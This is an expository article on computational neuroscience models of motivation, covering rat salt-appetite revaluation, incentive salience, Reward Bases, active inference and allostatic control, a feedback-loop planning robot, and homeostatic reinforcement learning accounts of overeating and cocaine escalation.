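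Whether rats need to eat a food in a new state of hunger before they adjust an action depends on how close that action is to the food. In a 1992 study by Balleine, rats had to press a lever or pull a chain and then open a flap to reach the food. Some had trained hungry and had never eaten this food on a full stomach. When he tested them full, they kept pressing the lever but seldom went through the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but went to the flap often. Opening the flap adjusted to the rats' current hunger at once, while pressing the lever still followed what they had learned in the old state.

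The flap might have smelled of food, which would have given the rats a direct reminder. In a more systematic study in 1995, Dickinson, Balleine and their colleagues found that earlier experience in the new state had a small effect on the action just before the food and a larger one on the action further away.

Salt can give the same result, so the type of need does not explain the contrast with the Dead Sea experiment. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague gave rats salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, a lever opened the salt door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the rats were later short of sodium, they pressed the lever more than they would have without the shortage, and more if they had tasted more salt in training. But both groups pressed equally often, so they evidently weren't pressing because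 they expected the lever to produce salt.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge these failures and attribute their own result to the Pavlovian signal. An explanation of the Dead Sea experiment should therefore also explain why the rats in the other experiments had to taste first.

### Rescaling a learned value

Robinson and Berridge interpret the lever's new attraction as incentive salience, the property of a signal or reward that draws an animal's attention and makes it approach. Berridge and his colleagues call this "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of an outcome. They think a person with an addiction may crave a drug without enjoying it much or expecting to.

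Zhang and colleagues proposed that the brain works out "wanting" afresh each time a signal appears, by combining the value it has learned with a factor for the current state of the body, κ (kappa). For a case like salt, the formula is:

W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

W(s) is the pull of the signal, r is the reward that has directly followed it, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of whatever comes later. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the signal's pull equals its learned value. In one of their simulations, the learned value of a salt signal settles near −1.3. A κ of 5 adds about 1.6, which raises the pull to roughly +0.3 in a single step without changing the learned value.

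They use a different version, in which κ multiplies r, for cases where a reward becomes more or less attractive but stays a reward. Multiplication fails for salt because κ is always positive, so a negative value stays negative. A κ of 5 would turn −1.3 into −6.5, and a rat short of sodium would flee the lever more vigorously. A negative multiplier would make the value positive, but it would also reverse the order of preference. Of three salt solutions worth −1.3, −0.8 and −0.3, the most disgusting would become the most attractive. Adding 1.6 to each value instead makes all three solutions attractive and keeps their order.

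A drug experiment gives the multiplying version some support. Rats learned that two signals came in a fixed order before sugar. Amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine systems, mainly increased the response of ventral pallidum neurons to the second signal. The model predicts this because κ acts only on the reward that comes next. This feature would also fit the food flap, which comes directly before the food, while the lever comes some steps earlier.

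The formula does not fully explain the salt result, though. It describes how much the value has to change but not how the brain changes it. Each appetite has its own κ, so the brain has to apply the factor for salt to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever. To do that, it must already have information about which taste each lever predicts, and a single learned value does not contain that information. Dayan and Berridge made this criticism, which carries some weight because Berridge helped devise the formula.

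### Predicting the taste itself

Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats used a world model. During training, the rats learned that one lever led to a salty taste. When that lever reappeared, they predicted the taste and judged it by their bodies' current state. The lever became attractive because the taste it predicted had become attractive. The sugar lever stayed as attractive as before because sodium shortage does not change the value of sugar.

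A planner usually judges a predicted outcome by looking up its value in memory, but the rats' only memories of strong salt were bad. Rats that planned this way would have kept avoiding the lever until they tasted salt again, just as Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty. Something other than memory must have supplied the information that salt was now good.

The rats' prediction may have been quite simple. Pavlov thought that a signal comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the thing it predicts, so the animal responds to the signal partly as it would to the thing. Pigeons, for instance, peck a disc differently depending on whether it signals food or water. The substitution is never complete. When the arrival of another rat predicts food, a hungry rat becomes unusually sociable rather than trying to eat the other rat. If the lever partly activated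 the brain's response to saltiness, the lever could take on the new value of saltiness without the rat imagining a sequence of future events.

Evidence from brain surgery also favours a simple mechanism. Wirsig and Grill reported in 1982 that rats without a neocortex, the region most often linked to complex planning, still changed their response to a learned salt signal when they became short of sodium. The orbitofrontal cortex may have contributed to the rats' behaviour in the Dead Sea experiment, but the revaluation does not seem to require it.

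Dayan and Berridge discuss another interpretation of incentive learning, from a 2005 paper by Daw, Niv and Dayan. A planning system might calculate that sugar water is better for a thirsty rat, but with some uncertainty because it has no experience of this situation. A habit system's estimate, which ignores the thirst, would be less uncertain, so the habit system would control behavior. Drinking sugar water while thirsty would remove the planning system's uncertainty. Predictions from a Pavlovian signal might be less uncertain from the start, since they don't depend on whether an action will work. The food flap doesn't fit this idea well, because opening it is also an action that may or may not work, yet it needed no earlier tasting.

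They also suggest that long training may make the predicted outcome less specific, so that the animal expects something like "tasty food" rather than a particular taste. A change that affects only the particular taste would not change the animal's behaviour. This might explain a maze experiment that Thistlethwaite published in 1952. Rats trained for a long time while thirsty kept running to the water when they were hungry, until they had a chance to eat the food while hungry. Spence and Lippitt's rats, which had trained while neither hungry nor thirsty, tended to adjust on the first trial.

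Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody had yet written a full algorithm for this kind of revaluation. They show that the rat must have information about what the outcome is and what it is worth in the rat's present state, but they do not settle how the brain stores either.

### A separate prediction for each need

Millidge and colleagues found a way to produce the result without a world model. In their Reward Bases model, the learner divides reward into several dimensions, such as salt, sugar and water, and learns a separate value for each. The value for salt is an estimate of how much salt to expect from a situation onwards. Each value follows the ordinary update rule, using only its own kind of reward. When the learner has to act, it combines them:

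V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Each weight m reflects how much the body currently needs that kind of reward, and can be negative. If the weights never change, the model gives the same values as an ordinary learner.

Suppose each squirt of salt counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After about 15 pairings, the salt prediction for the salt lever reaches 0.8. Suppose also that the sugar lever has a sugar prediction of 0.8 and the weight on sugar stays at 1. The weight on salt is −1 when the body has plenty of sodium and rises to 2 in a shortage.

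| Lever | Salt predicted | Sugar predicted | Value with plenty of sodium | Value in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Sugar | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever's value goes from −0.8 to +1.6 without any new learning, because the prediction stays at 0.8 and only the weight changes. The other two levers keep their values, as they did for the rats. The learner stores only a running estimate of salt to come, which is much less than a map of what leads to what, and doesn't include the fact that a squirt of salt comes next.

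In their simulation, Millidge and colleagues changed the salt weight from −1 to 0.5. They chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the model explains why the lever's value changed sign but does not predict the size of the change. They suggest that the brain could set each weight in proportion to the gap between the set point and the current level, so that a shortage would make the weight positive and an excess would make it negative. By that rule, an animal exactly at its set point should be indifferent to a salt signal, however strong the solution, whereas under Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula a very large dose would still be a punishment.

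The model also predicts that dopamine neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues tested this on existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which had learned to associate pictures with juice or banana. In seven neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals for juice and banana. The researchers call this preliminary, which seems right given the small sample.

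The model can only reweight dimensions that the learner has already been tracking. A rat with predictions for salt, sugar and water can respond at once to any change in those three needs. But if its body came to need a substance that it had kept no prediction for, it would have nothing to reweight. It also could not represent salt as good only when water comes with it, unless it had kept a separate estimate for the two together.

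An alternative, the successor representation, avoids this limit by recording how often each situation leads to every other one. It can then work out values for any new set of rewards, but it needs more memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stored 1,296 numbers, while Reward Bases stored 108 and performed about as well. Millidge and colleagues argue that animals can manage with Reward Bases because their needs vary within a familiar range. They don't deny that mammals also use world models.

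Dickinson and Balleine's results are harder to explain with the model. If the rats had learned how much water to expect from pressing the lever, thirst should have raised the value of pressing at once. In another version of the model, animals learn more slowly about rewards they don't currently need. Rats that trained hungry would then have learned little about the water in the sugar solution, which would explain why they did not favour the lever when thirsty. But the rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty in earlier sessions were also trained on the lever only while hungry, and they did favour it. Their earlier drinking must have changed how they valued the sugar water itself, and a learned total of expected water does not account for that change.

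### Learned predictions and inherited responses

Reward Bases starts with a salt dimension, which Millidge and colleagues call "hardwired". They suggest that the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors the body, calculates its weight. Dayan and Berridge likewise suspect that the revaluation relies on innate circuits beneath the cortex. A fourth explanation centers on this division and also uses it to explain incentive learning.

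On this view, the brain has a learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering part in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with mostly innate circuits. The learning part builds a model of the world and makes many narrow predictions, for example that a salty taste is coming and the mouth should produce saliva. It also makes one broad prediction of how well things will go. The steering part has no access to the world model. It receives these predictions, along with signals from the body, and sends back a positive or negative signal that encourages or discourages whatever the animal is thinking of doing.

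In the Dead Sea experiment, the salt lever produced the same narrow prediction before and after the injections. An innate circuit made salt repellent when sodium was plentiful and attractive when sodium was short. The rat didn't have to learn anything about the shortage, because the rule connecting shortage with salt was already in the steering part.

The account explains the other experiments by supposing that narrow predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the broad one extends further back from the outcome. If a narrow prediction kept a fifth of its strength at each step, it would have 0.2 of its full strength one step before the drink and 0.008 three steps before. The steering part would still receive a usable signal at the food flap, but almost nothing at the lever. There the rat would rely on its broad prediction, which changes only after the rat learns from experience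 that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. The fading is plausible because animals learn a Pavlovian association much less well when even a few seconds separate the signal from the outcome.

The 1983 salt experiment also fits this explanation. If just being in the cage produced a weak prediction of salt, the steering part of a sodium-deprived rat's brain would respond favorably to almost anything the rat thought of doing there. Pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do, whether or not the lever had ever opened the salt door.

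The fading is the least certain part of this explanation. Dickinson once ate watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it. That fits a short-range prediction. But once he had tasted the fruit and gagged, even the distant thought of it would presumably have made him feel sick, so some bodily predictions must reach further than others. It is also unclear why they fade. They may be learned slowly across a delay, in which case longer training should extend their range, or the circuits that make them may be too small to recognise a plan with several steps.

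The salt result may also have a more ordinary explanation. The rats' food was probably a little salty, and they may have been slightly short of salt at times. They could have learned that salt is good when they lack it, then applied this to a much stronger solution and a much greater shortage. Something similar may have happened with sugar water. When experimenters used a weaker solution, thirsty rats favoured its lever straight away, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Raising rats on a diet with tightly controlled sodium would help test this explanation for salt.

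If the innate explanation is right, each rat inherited the rule that saltiness is worth approaching when sodium is short, and had only to learn that the lever signalled saltiness. Together, the rule and the learned association made the rat approach a lever it had always avoided. Learning can attach such a rule to any signal, whether a lever, a tone or volcanic smoke, but it does not create the underlying need.

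A designer of artificial learners might be able to use the same arrangement to influence what a system pursues without foreseeing the concepts it will learn. The designer would specify a few bodily signals and fixed responses to them, and the system would learn to predict the signals. A robot that had always steered around a charging station might then approach it the first time its battery ran low. This would work only for needs the designer had thought of, and only if the predictions reached the part that produces the fixed responses in time to affect a plan with many steps.

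The fixed part would also respond to predictions, accurate or not. People who can cry on demand often do it by imagining something sad, and a machine with a world model might learn to trigger its built-in responses in a similar way. The taste of salt can mislead rats in a simpler way. The nerve fibres that detect sodium also respond to lithium, and sodium-depleted rats that have tried neither salt like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, although it does not replace the sodium they lack. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) reproduced this preference with a simulated rat in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. The simulated rat starts with an innate estimate of what a salty taste will do for its body, and can correct the estimate only by drinking and registering the effect.

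## Agents that simulate their own regulation in advance

The rats in the salt experiment revalued a lever at once, but they may not have looked more than a moment ahead. Some artificial agents look further ahead by running a model of their own bodies and surroundings, and they act on what it predicts. Many of their designers use active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed by extending an account of perception to action.

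### Expectations that work as set points

According to active inference, the brain continually predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain can revise the prediction, or the body can act to change the input until the two match. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) applies this to the regulation of the body. An animal has a standing expectation of normal temperature, which serves as a set point. If the animal overheats, the signals from its body differ from this expectation, and sweating cools it until they match again.

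An animal has to act to get food, because reflexes like sweating cannot provide it. Blood sugar rises minutes or hours after a meal, so waiting for it to return to the needed level would give the animal little guidance on what to do. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that animals learn how the taste of food and the feeling of a full stomach relate to the later rise in blood sugar. The animals can then act to produce those sensations, using them as a proxy for blood sugar.

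An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss fits this proposal. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. A second key then delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water by mouth learned to peck the second key, although water satisfies thirst by either route.

### Drive as surprise

Active inference measures an error by its improbability. The surprise of an internal state H is −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of H under the agent's expectations (or the probability density, if H is continuous). The agent need not feel surprised. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* gives the example of the reflex that controls blood pressure, which implicitly "expects" a narrow range, so a reading outside that range has high surprise.

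If the expectation is a bell curve centred on the set point H*, with variance σ², then:

−ln p(H) = (H − H*)² / 2σ² + constant

The constant is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which state the agent prefers. The remaining term, a squared distance from the set point, is a drive. With a set point of 37°C and a standard deviation of half a degree, a temperature of 38°C has 2 units more surprise than 37°C, and 39°C has 8 units more. A narrower bell curve would make the same fever more surprising. Its precision, the active inference term for the inverse of the variance, would be higher.

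Every drive in Keramati and Gutkin's family can be written this way by making p(H) proportional to e^(−D(H)), so that the surprise equals D(H) plus a constant. For a single need, their drive with n = 4 and m = 2 corresponds to a bell curve with a variance of one half. The connection is not a coincidence, since *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* notes that they cited active inference to explain why the body has a preferred state at all.

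### Reflex, anticipation and choice in one model

Alec Tschantz, Laura Barca, Domenico Maisto, Christopher Buckley, Anil Seth and Giovanni Pezzulo (2022) combined these ideas in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using active inference*, published in *Biological Psychology*. Interoceptive control means control of the body's internal state. The 2024 review *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* describes how they built the agent up from a reflex.

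The reflex predicts only what the body's sensors should read now, and it corrects any difference. To make it anticipate, Tschantz and colleagues let the set point depend on what the agent inferred about its surroundings, so that a cue could change the set point before the body's state changed. For goal-directed control, they added a planner that works in discrete steps. It predicts the body temperature that would follow from each course of action, through to the end of that course, and compares it with a preferred temperature of zero on the model's scale. The continuous level below the planner then carries out the chosen course.

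Changing a set point in advance is a form of allostasis, the regulation of the body by prediction. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of strong sunlight, which heats an animal at once and dehydrates it later. An animal that can predict both effects can act before either occurs. It may also accept a temporary deviation from its usual state, such as a change in heart rate and hormone levels before a likely fight.

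Suppose the sun is about to warm a body by 2 degrees. A reflex with a fixed set point of 0 does nothing until the heat arrives, and the body reaches +2. If a cue lowers the set point to −1, the reflex cools the body to −1 first, and the sun then warms it only to +1. The sum of the squared deviations falls from 4 to 2. Keramati and Gutkin's agents learned from reward to respond to a cue for cooling, whereas here the cue changes the reflex's set point.

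Regulation also failed in some simulations, depending on precision. When the agent gave the wrong precision to errors in its bodily signals, it had the wrong sensitivity to changes in its own state and failed to adjust. When its set point was too imprecise compared with the signals, it revised its belief about the set point instead of correcting its body.

The more precise an agent's expected temperature is relative to the sensed signal, the more error is left for its reflex to correct. As a simplified example, suppose the body is 2 degrees above the expected temperature, and the agent's belief settles at an average of the expected and sensed temperatures, weighted by precision. If the expectation is four times as precise as the signal, the belief settles 0.4 degrees above the expected temperature, which leaves an error of 1.6 degrees for the reflex to correct. If the expectation is only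 a quarter as precise as the signal, the belief settles 1.6 degrees above the expected temperature and leaves an error of 0.4 degrees. In this second case, the agent has removed most of the error by revising its belief, without cooling its body.

### Choosing between predicted futures

An agent comparing plans has no future observations yet, so it cannot calculate their surprise. Instead, it gives each plan a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. One part of the score, risk, measures how far the predicted observations depart from those the agent expects, which serve as its goals. Another part, ambiguity, measures how poorly the observations would reveal the agent's actual state. The score also falls if the agent would learn something new about how observations relate to states.

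For example, an overheated animal might have a choice between lying under a tree and lying in a pond, both of which it knows well. Its goal is an expectation that it will feel comfortable with a probability of 0.9 and hot with a probability of 0.1. The tree cools it 80 per cent of the time, and its skin correctly senses whether it has cooled. The pond always cools it, but the water numbs its skin, so it still feels hot 10 per cent of the time.

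| Action | Chance of feeling comfortable | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie under the tree | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Lie in the pond | 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The risk for the tree is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. The agent favours the tree, even though the pond would cool it better, because its skin readings would be unreliable in the pond. These agents usually turn the scores into probabilities and choose at random according to them, so this agent would choose the tree 57 per cent of the time.

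The result depends heavily on what the agent expects. If it expects to feel comfortable with a probability of 0.999, the pond scores better than the tree (0.69 against 0.88, where lower is better). Under the original expectation, a place that always felt comfortable would have a risk of 0.11, which is worse than the tree. This is because the agent tries to match its expectation of feeling hot one time in ten.

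Minimising free energy does not guarantee good regulation. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) tested an agent with only homeostatic control. It regulated itself worst of the models in the study, staying viable for an average of 41 per cent of each run. It chose to play 87 per cent of the time and ate only when it very strongly believed it was hungry. It never chose to explore, even when its needs were satisfied.

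### What replaces reward

An active inference agent stores its goals as probabilities of future observations in the same model it uses to perceive and predict, whereas a homeostatic reinforcement learner has a separate reward signal. A designer can change the active inference agent's goals by changing those probabilities, and the agent can replan without new rewards if its model already predicts which actions lead to the new outcome.

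Both approaches allow planning. Keramati and Gutkin also outlined an agent that predicts what an action will deliver and calculates the fall in drive before acting. A clearer difference is that their reward depends on changes in drive, while expected free energy sums the predicted error at each step. An active inference agent therefore avoids long periods of hunger without the discounting that Keramati and Gutkin's agent needed.

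However, a reinforcement learner could be punished for its level of drive in the same way. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* accepts that reinforcement learning and active inference may be formally equivalent. According to the paper, active inference mainly adds a common unit for the value of information and of preferred outcomes, so an agent can trade one against the other.

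Critics object that a theorist can choose expectations to fit any behaviour, for example by saying that an animal that starves itself expects to be empty. It is hard to think of behaviour that would contradict the proposal in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021), which Kelkar had not implemented. The proposal treats career goals, habits and even single thoughts as regulated variables, and it explains fasting as the regulation of something of a higher order than hunger. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* makes the related point that free energy is only a mathematical measure of mismatch, so its biological content has to come from somewhere else, in this case homeostasis.

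The best way to avoid circularity is to fix the expectations before looking at the behaviour. For example, a physiologist can measure the temperature an animal defends, and the model must then predict what the animal will do somewhere new. Defining reward as whatever animals seek is circular in a similar way, and Keramati and Gutkin answer that complaint by pointing out that physiological stability is observable. This approach works for temperature and salt, but much less well for a career, because nobody can measure a career's set point separately from what the person does.

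Researchers can also check estimates of precision against separate data. In an experiment described in the 2024 review, people swallowed a vibrating capsule and reported when they felt it. The researchers fitted a model to these reports, and its estimates of precision correlated with people's reaction times and the size of their brain responses, neither of which was used to fit the model. The result supports the account of bodily sensing but does not test whether goals are expectations.

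### A robot that simulates its feedback loops

An agent can look ahead without using probabilities. Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024) gave a small wheeled robot a planner made from simple feedback loops in *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning*. Each behaviour is a temporary loop. For example, an obstacle ahead produces an error signal, the robot turns until the error is gone, and the loop ends. The target also counts as a disturbance, which the robot counteracts by driving to it. The robot can only drive straight or turn 90 degrees left or right.

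One loop responds to one object, so it cannot plan a route. A supervising program simulates sequences of loops in a physics engine, software common in computer games that calculates how objects move and collide. The program builds the scene from the robot's laser scanner data. If driving straight would end in a collision, it simulates turning left or right and then driving on. It stores each result in a map and continues from the most promising one, judged by distance and direction to the target and to any obstacles. It then sends the best sequence to the motors. The robot doesn't need to practice in the place first, because its designers supplied the physics.

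In the first test, the robot faced a dead end. A version that only reacted drove into it before turning away, while all four planning versions avoided it. Planning took 14 to 30 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between motor updates.

In the second test, an obstacle stood between the robot and a target one metre away on a walled track. Each version had nine runs.

| How the robot chose its behaviour | Average number of simulated states | Average planning time | Found a plan |
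|---|---|---|---|
| Reacted to one disturbance at a time | none | none | no |
| Simulated whole loops | 7 | not reported | no |
| Simulated driving in steps of 27 cm | 34 | 62 ms | yes |
| Split a loop after a simulated collision | 24 | 45 ms | yes |
| Split loops and tracked whether the obstacle was still in the way | 24 | 51 ms | yes |

The planner that used whole loops failed because every sequence it simulated ended in a collision. The successful versions could stop a drive partway, which gave them more places to turn. Each of these turning points is a sub-goal in a modest sense, since the robot goes there only to start the next loop. The version that split loops without tracking the obstacle succeeded partly because the track had walls, as one of its simulated drives would never have ended without a wall or a distance limit.

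Planning time rose closely with the number of simulated objects, so this method might be too slow for a busy street. The physics engine also only had to represent a small, mostly still environment, which is easier than predicting a body's needs over hours.

A shorter paper by Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024), *Closed-loop multi-step planning with innate physics knowledge*, reports ten more runs of an overtaking test. The planner found a route every time, in about 64 milliseconds. The reactive robot never reached the target and had eight collisions, while the planning robot brushed the obstacle twice. With so few runs, the difference in collisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

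Lafratta and colleagues attribute the two contacts to small errors that built up as the robot moved. Their longer paper describes a likely source of these errors. The simulated behaviours were feedback loops, but the real robot ran its motors for the durations calculated in simulation instead of steering by live readings, partly because its scanner was unreliable during turns. The robot could plan ahead, but it had lost some of the correction that makes a feedback loop robust.

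### Several needs and no foresight

Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, simulated an agent that had two needs and did not look ahead. This is almost the opposite of the Tschantz model, which they criticise for having only one need. They use "allostasis" more broadly, for keeping the whole body stable when its needs conflict, and treat prediction as a further layer.

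In one simulated agent, each of two needs drives a group of simulated neurons that inhibits the other group, so the stronger need usually determines where the agent goes. In 50 runs with needs for security and arousal, the agent moved much as rodents do in an open arena, keeping to the walls and its home corner and sometimes crossing the centre. In another 50 runs, it needed water from one corner and warmth from an area that gradually shrank. The agent followed the shrinking area and neglected neither need, but it regulated both less well as the warm area moved away from the water. Quieting both groups of neurons each time the agent satisfied a need improved its regulation.

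Unlike Lafratta's robot, which had one goal, this agent could balance two needs. But it responded to them only as they arose and could not compare future routes as the robot did. If it had simulated the journey, it might have drunk extra water before a long trip to the warm area. Research on active inference has since turned to competing needs, in papers such as *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) and *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026). The second paper distinguishes giving a bodily signal more precision from giving a preference more weight.

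### Acting on a false prediction

Simulation lets a system correct a deviation it has only predicted, and the prediction may be wrong. If clouds cover the sun in the earlier example, the body that cooled itself in advance ends up a degree too cold. A distorted scan could make Lafratta's robot steer around an obstacle that isn't there. Comparing many plans can make the problem worse, because the plan with the best predicted result may be the one with the largest prediction error.

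A thermostat with a working sensor soon registers the effect of a mistaken correction, but a planner may not detect a mistake that makes it avoid something. For example, an animal that stays out of a valley because it predicts dangerous heat there never measures the valley's temperature, so the prediction can stay wrong for as long as the animal acts on it.

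## A simulated agent that overeats

An animal has to predict what a meal will do to its body, because the effect takes minutes or hours to appear. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents make this prediction from taste and smell. A mouthful changes the agent's body by an amount K, but the reward is the fall in drive that would result from the agent's estimate of that change, K̂.

The proof that seeking reward keeps the body near its set point holds only if this estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. If the estimate is biased, or if the reward includes anything besides the fall in drive, an agent that follows its signals exactly can still regulate its body badly.

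### Water in the mouth and water in the stomach

In the 1969 experiment with two keys, only the animals that got their water by mouth learned to peck the second key. They pecked it more and more often, then slowed down. In another test, groups received different shares of their water by mouth and straight into the stomach, but they stopped after the same total. Learning to peck therefore depended on taste, while stopping depended on how much water had entered the body.

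Keramati and Gutkin reproduced both results in simulation. Agents that drank by mouth learned to expect one unit of water per peck, and pecking lost its value as they approached the set point. For agents that received water directly into the stomach, the researchers fixed the expected amount at zero, so these agents never learned to peck and stayed thirsty. Agents that received half of each unit by mouth expected only half a unit. They pecked more slowly but took the same total amount of water.

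Salt appetite doesn't follow the total as closely. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, modelled an experiment on mice that were short of sodium. Putting salt water into the stomach beforehand did not reduce how much salt water the mice drank, but a strong salty taste in the mouth during the test did. The test lasted only ten minutes, which may have been too short for the salt in the stomach to have an effect.

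Animals also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the taste makes animals overestimate how much saccharin will benefit the body. Suppose an agent is three units short of energy, its drive is the square of the shortage, and it estimates that each sip supplies one unit. It expects the first sip to reduce its drive from 9 to 4, so it receives a reward of 5. Because the sip supplies no energy, the agent is still three units short, and every later sip also brings a reward of 5 until the estimate changes.

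### Signals that arrive after the taste

Uchida and colleagues include a rule for correcting the estimate:

K̂ ← K̂ + α(K − K̂)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, an agent that initially values a calorie-free sip at one unit will value it at about 0.1 after 22 sips. To use such a rule, a brain has to measure the real effect, which occurs later, and connect that effect with the right food.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a signal that could provide the measurement. They recorded from dopamine neurons in thirsty mice that had five minutes to drink. About a fifth of the neurons responded to licking. About ten minutes after the mice began drinking, when the bottle was gone, 39 per cent of the neurons became active as the water reached the blood. A salt solution that dehydrates the body produced the response to licking but not the later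 one. Mice also learned to prefer one of two fluids only because it rehydrated them better, unless the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

This study supports the distinction between taste and bodily effect, and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues suggests that it may be key evidence for the theory. But Keramati and Gutkin's agents receive their whole reward when they taste, and the model has no later signal. The late response followed plain water, which the mice presumably knew well, so it looks more like a measurement of K than a sign that the estimate was wrong.

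For food, the early and late signals go to different parts of the brain. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, measured dopamine while mice drank a liquid diet. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine peaked almost at once and then fell. In part of the amygdala, a region involved in learning by association, it built up over the first minute and stayed high. Nutrients put directly into the stomach raised dopamine in that part of the amygdala after about 48 seconds, but did not raise it in the nucleus accumbens. Some amygdala neurons responded less and less to a calorie-free sweetener within a single session, while their response to sugar held steady, as expected if the brain were correcting its estimate.

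Animals seem to connect these late signals with flavours rather than with actions in general. They learn to lick a flavoured drink that brings nutrients to the stomach, but they do not learn to press a lever for the same nutrients. In an apparent exception, Epstein and Teitelbaum reported in 1962 that rats would press a bar for them. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a history from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, a researcher named Holman could not replicate this in preliminary studies. The restriction to flavours would explain the result with the two keys better than an estimate fixed at zero does. If the brain corrected its estimate for every action, the stomach group would eventually have learned to peck. Water in the stomach may well have had value for those animals, but they had no flavour to connect it with.

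The connection can also form after a long delay. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice a sweet grape drink and made them ill half an hour later. The illness reactivated amygdala neurons that had responded to the drink, and the mice avoided it from then on. But mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water, so an animal's estimate may be hardest to correct for the most familiar foods.

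The evidence for people is weaker. According to *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review from October 2026, the finding that sweetness and calories can be distinct sources of reward in rodents does not establish how children choose their food.

### Food with a bonus

Correcting the estimate would not stop all overeating. Stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens makes animals eat more high-fat food, and drugs that act on dopamine receptors can keep them eating long after they have met their energy needs. Keramati and Gutkin represented the appeal of very palatable food by adding a term T to the reward, whatever the state of the body:

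r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

The simulated agents started with an internal state 50 units below the set point. With normal food, for which T was zero, the internal state rose to the set point and stayed there. With palatable food of the same nutritional content, it settled above the set point, and the agents ate more in total. Agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the palatable one, and their internal state again settled above the set point.

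A simpler agent shows why the eating stops where it does. Suppose its drive is x², where x is the number of units above the set point. Each bite adds one unit, and the agent looks only one bite ahead. The next bite changes the drive from x² to (x + 1)², so the reward for that bite is T − (2x + 1). The agent eats as long as T is greater than 2x + 1.

| Units above the set point | Reward for the next bite, T = 0 | Reward for the next bite, T = 9 |
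|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | −1 | 8 |
| 1 | −3 | 6 |
| 2 | −5 | 4 |
| 3 | −7 | 2 |
| 4 | −9 | 0 |

The agent stops eating at the set point when T = 0 and four units above it when T = 9, where the bonus exactly cancels the punishment for another bite. The drive still keeps it from eating forever.

Keramati and Gutkin show that, for a squared drive, adding the bonus T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), which is 4.5 units in this example. It also has the same effect as making the agent underestimate its internal state by 4.5 units, so it acts as if it were hungrier than it is. If each bite supplied three units instead of one, the same bonus would shift the set point by only 1.5 units. The model therefore predicts the most overeating for food that gives a lot of pleasure and little nutrition per bite.

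The simulation shows that a system with a working set point, an accurate estimate and a normal response to being too full can still settle at the wrong level. It doesn't explain why some food carries a bonus, since the researchers added T themselves.

### A set point that rises

The agents with palatable food kept their original set point, but addictive drugs may move it. In *Misdeed of the need*, Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin (2017) discuss the idea that cocaine changes an animal's needs and so reorganises its goals. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) set out the full model in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*. In the model, a dose is rewarding because it quickly raises an internal variable, probably related to the effects of dopamine, closer to its set point. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and time without the drug lowers it again.

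This accounts for a well-known result with rats. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day took a steady amount, while those with six hours took more and more, until their intake was 200 per cent higher than the one-hour group's. In the simulation, 23 hours without the drug undid the effect of one hour with it, but 18 hours did not undo the effect of six. The body also clears more of the drug when its level is higher, so maintaining a higher set point takes more doses. With three hours of access a day, the simulated rise and recovery cancelled out. The model predicts that, on this schedule, rats whose intake had already escalated would stay at their higher rate and rats new to the drug would not escalate.

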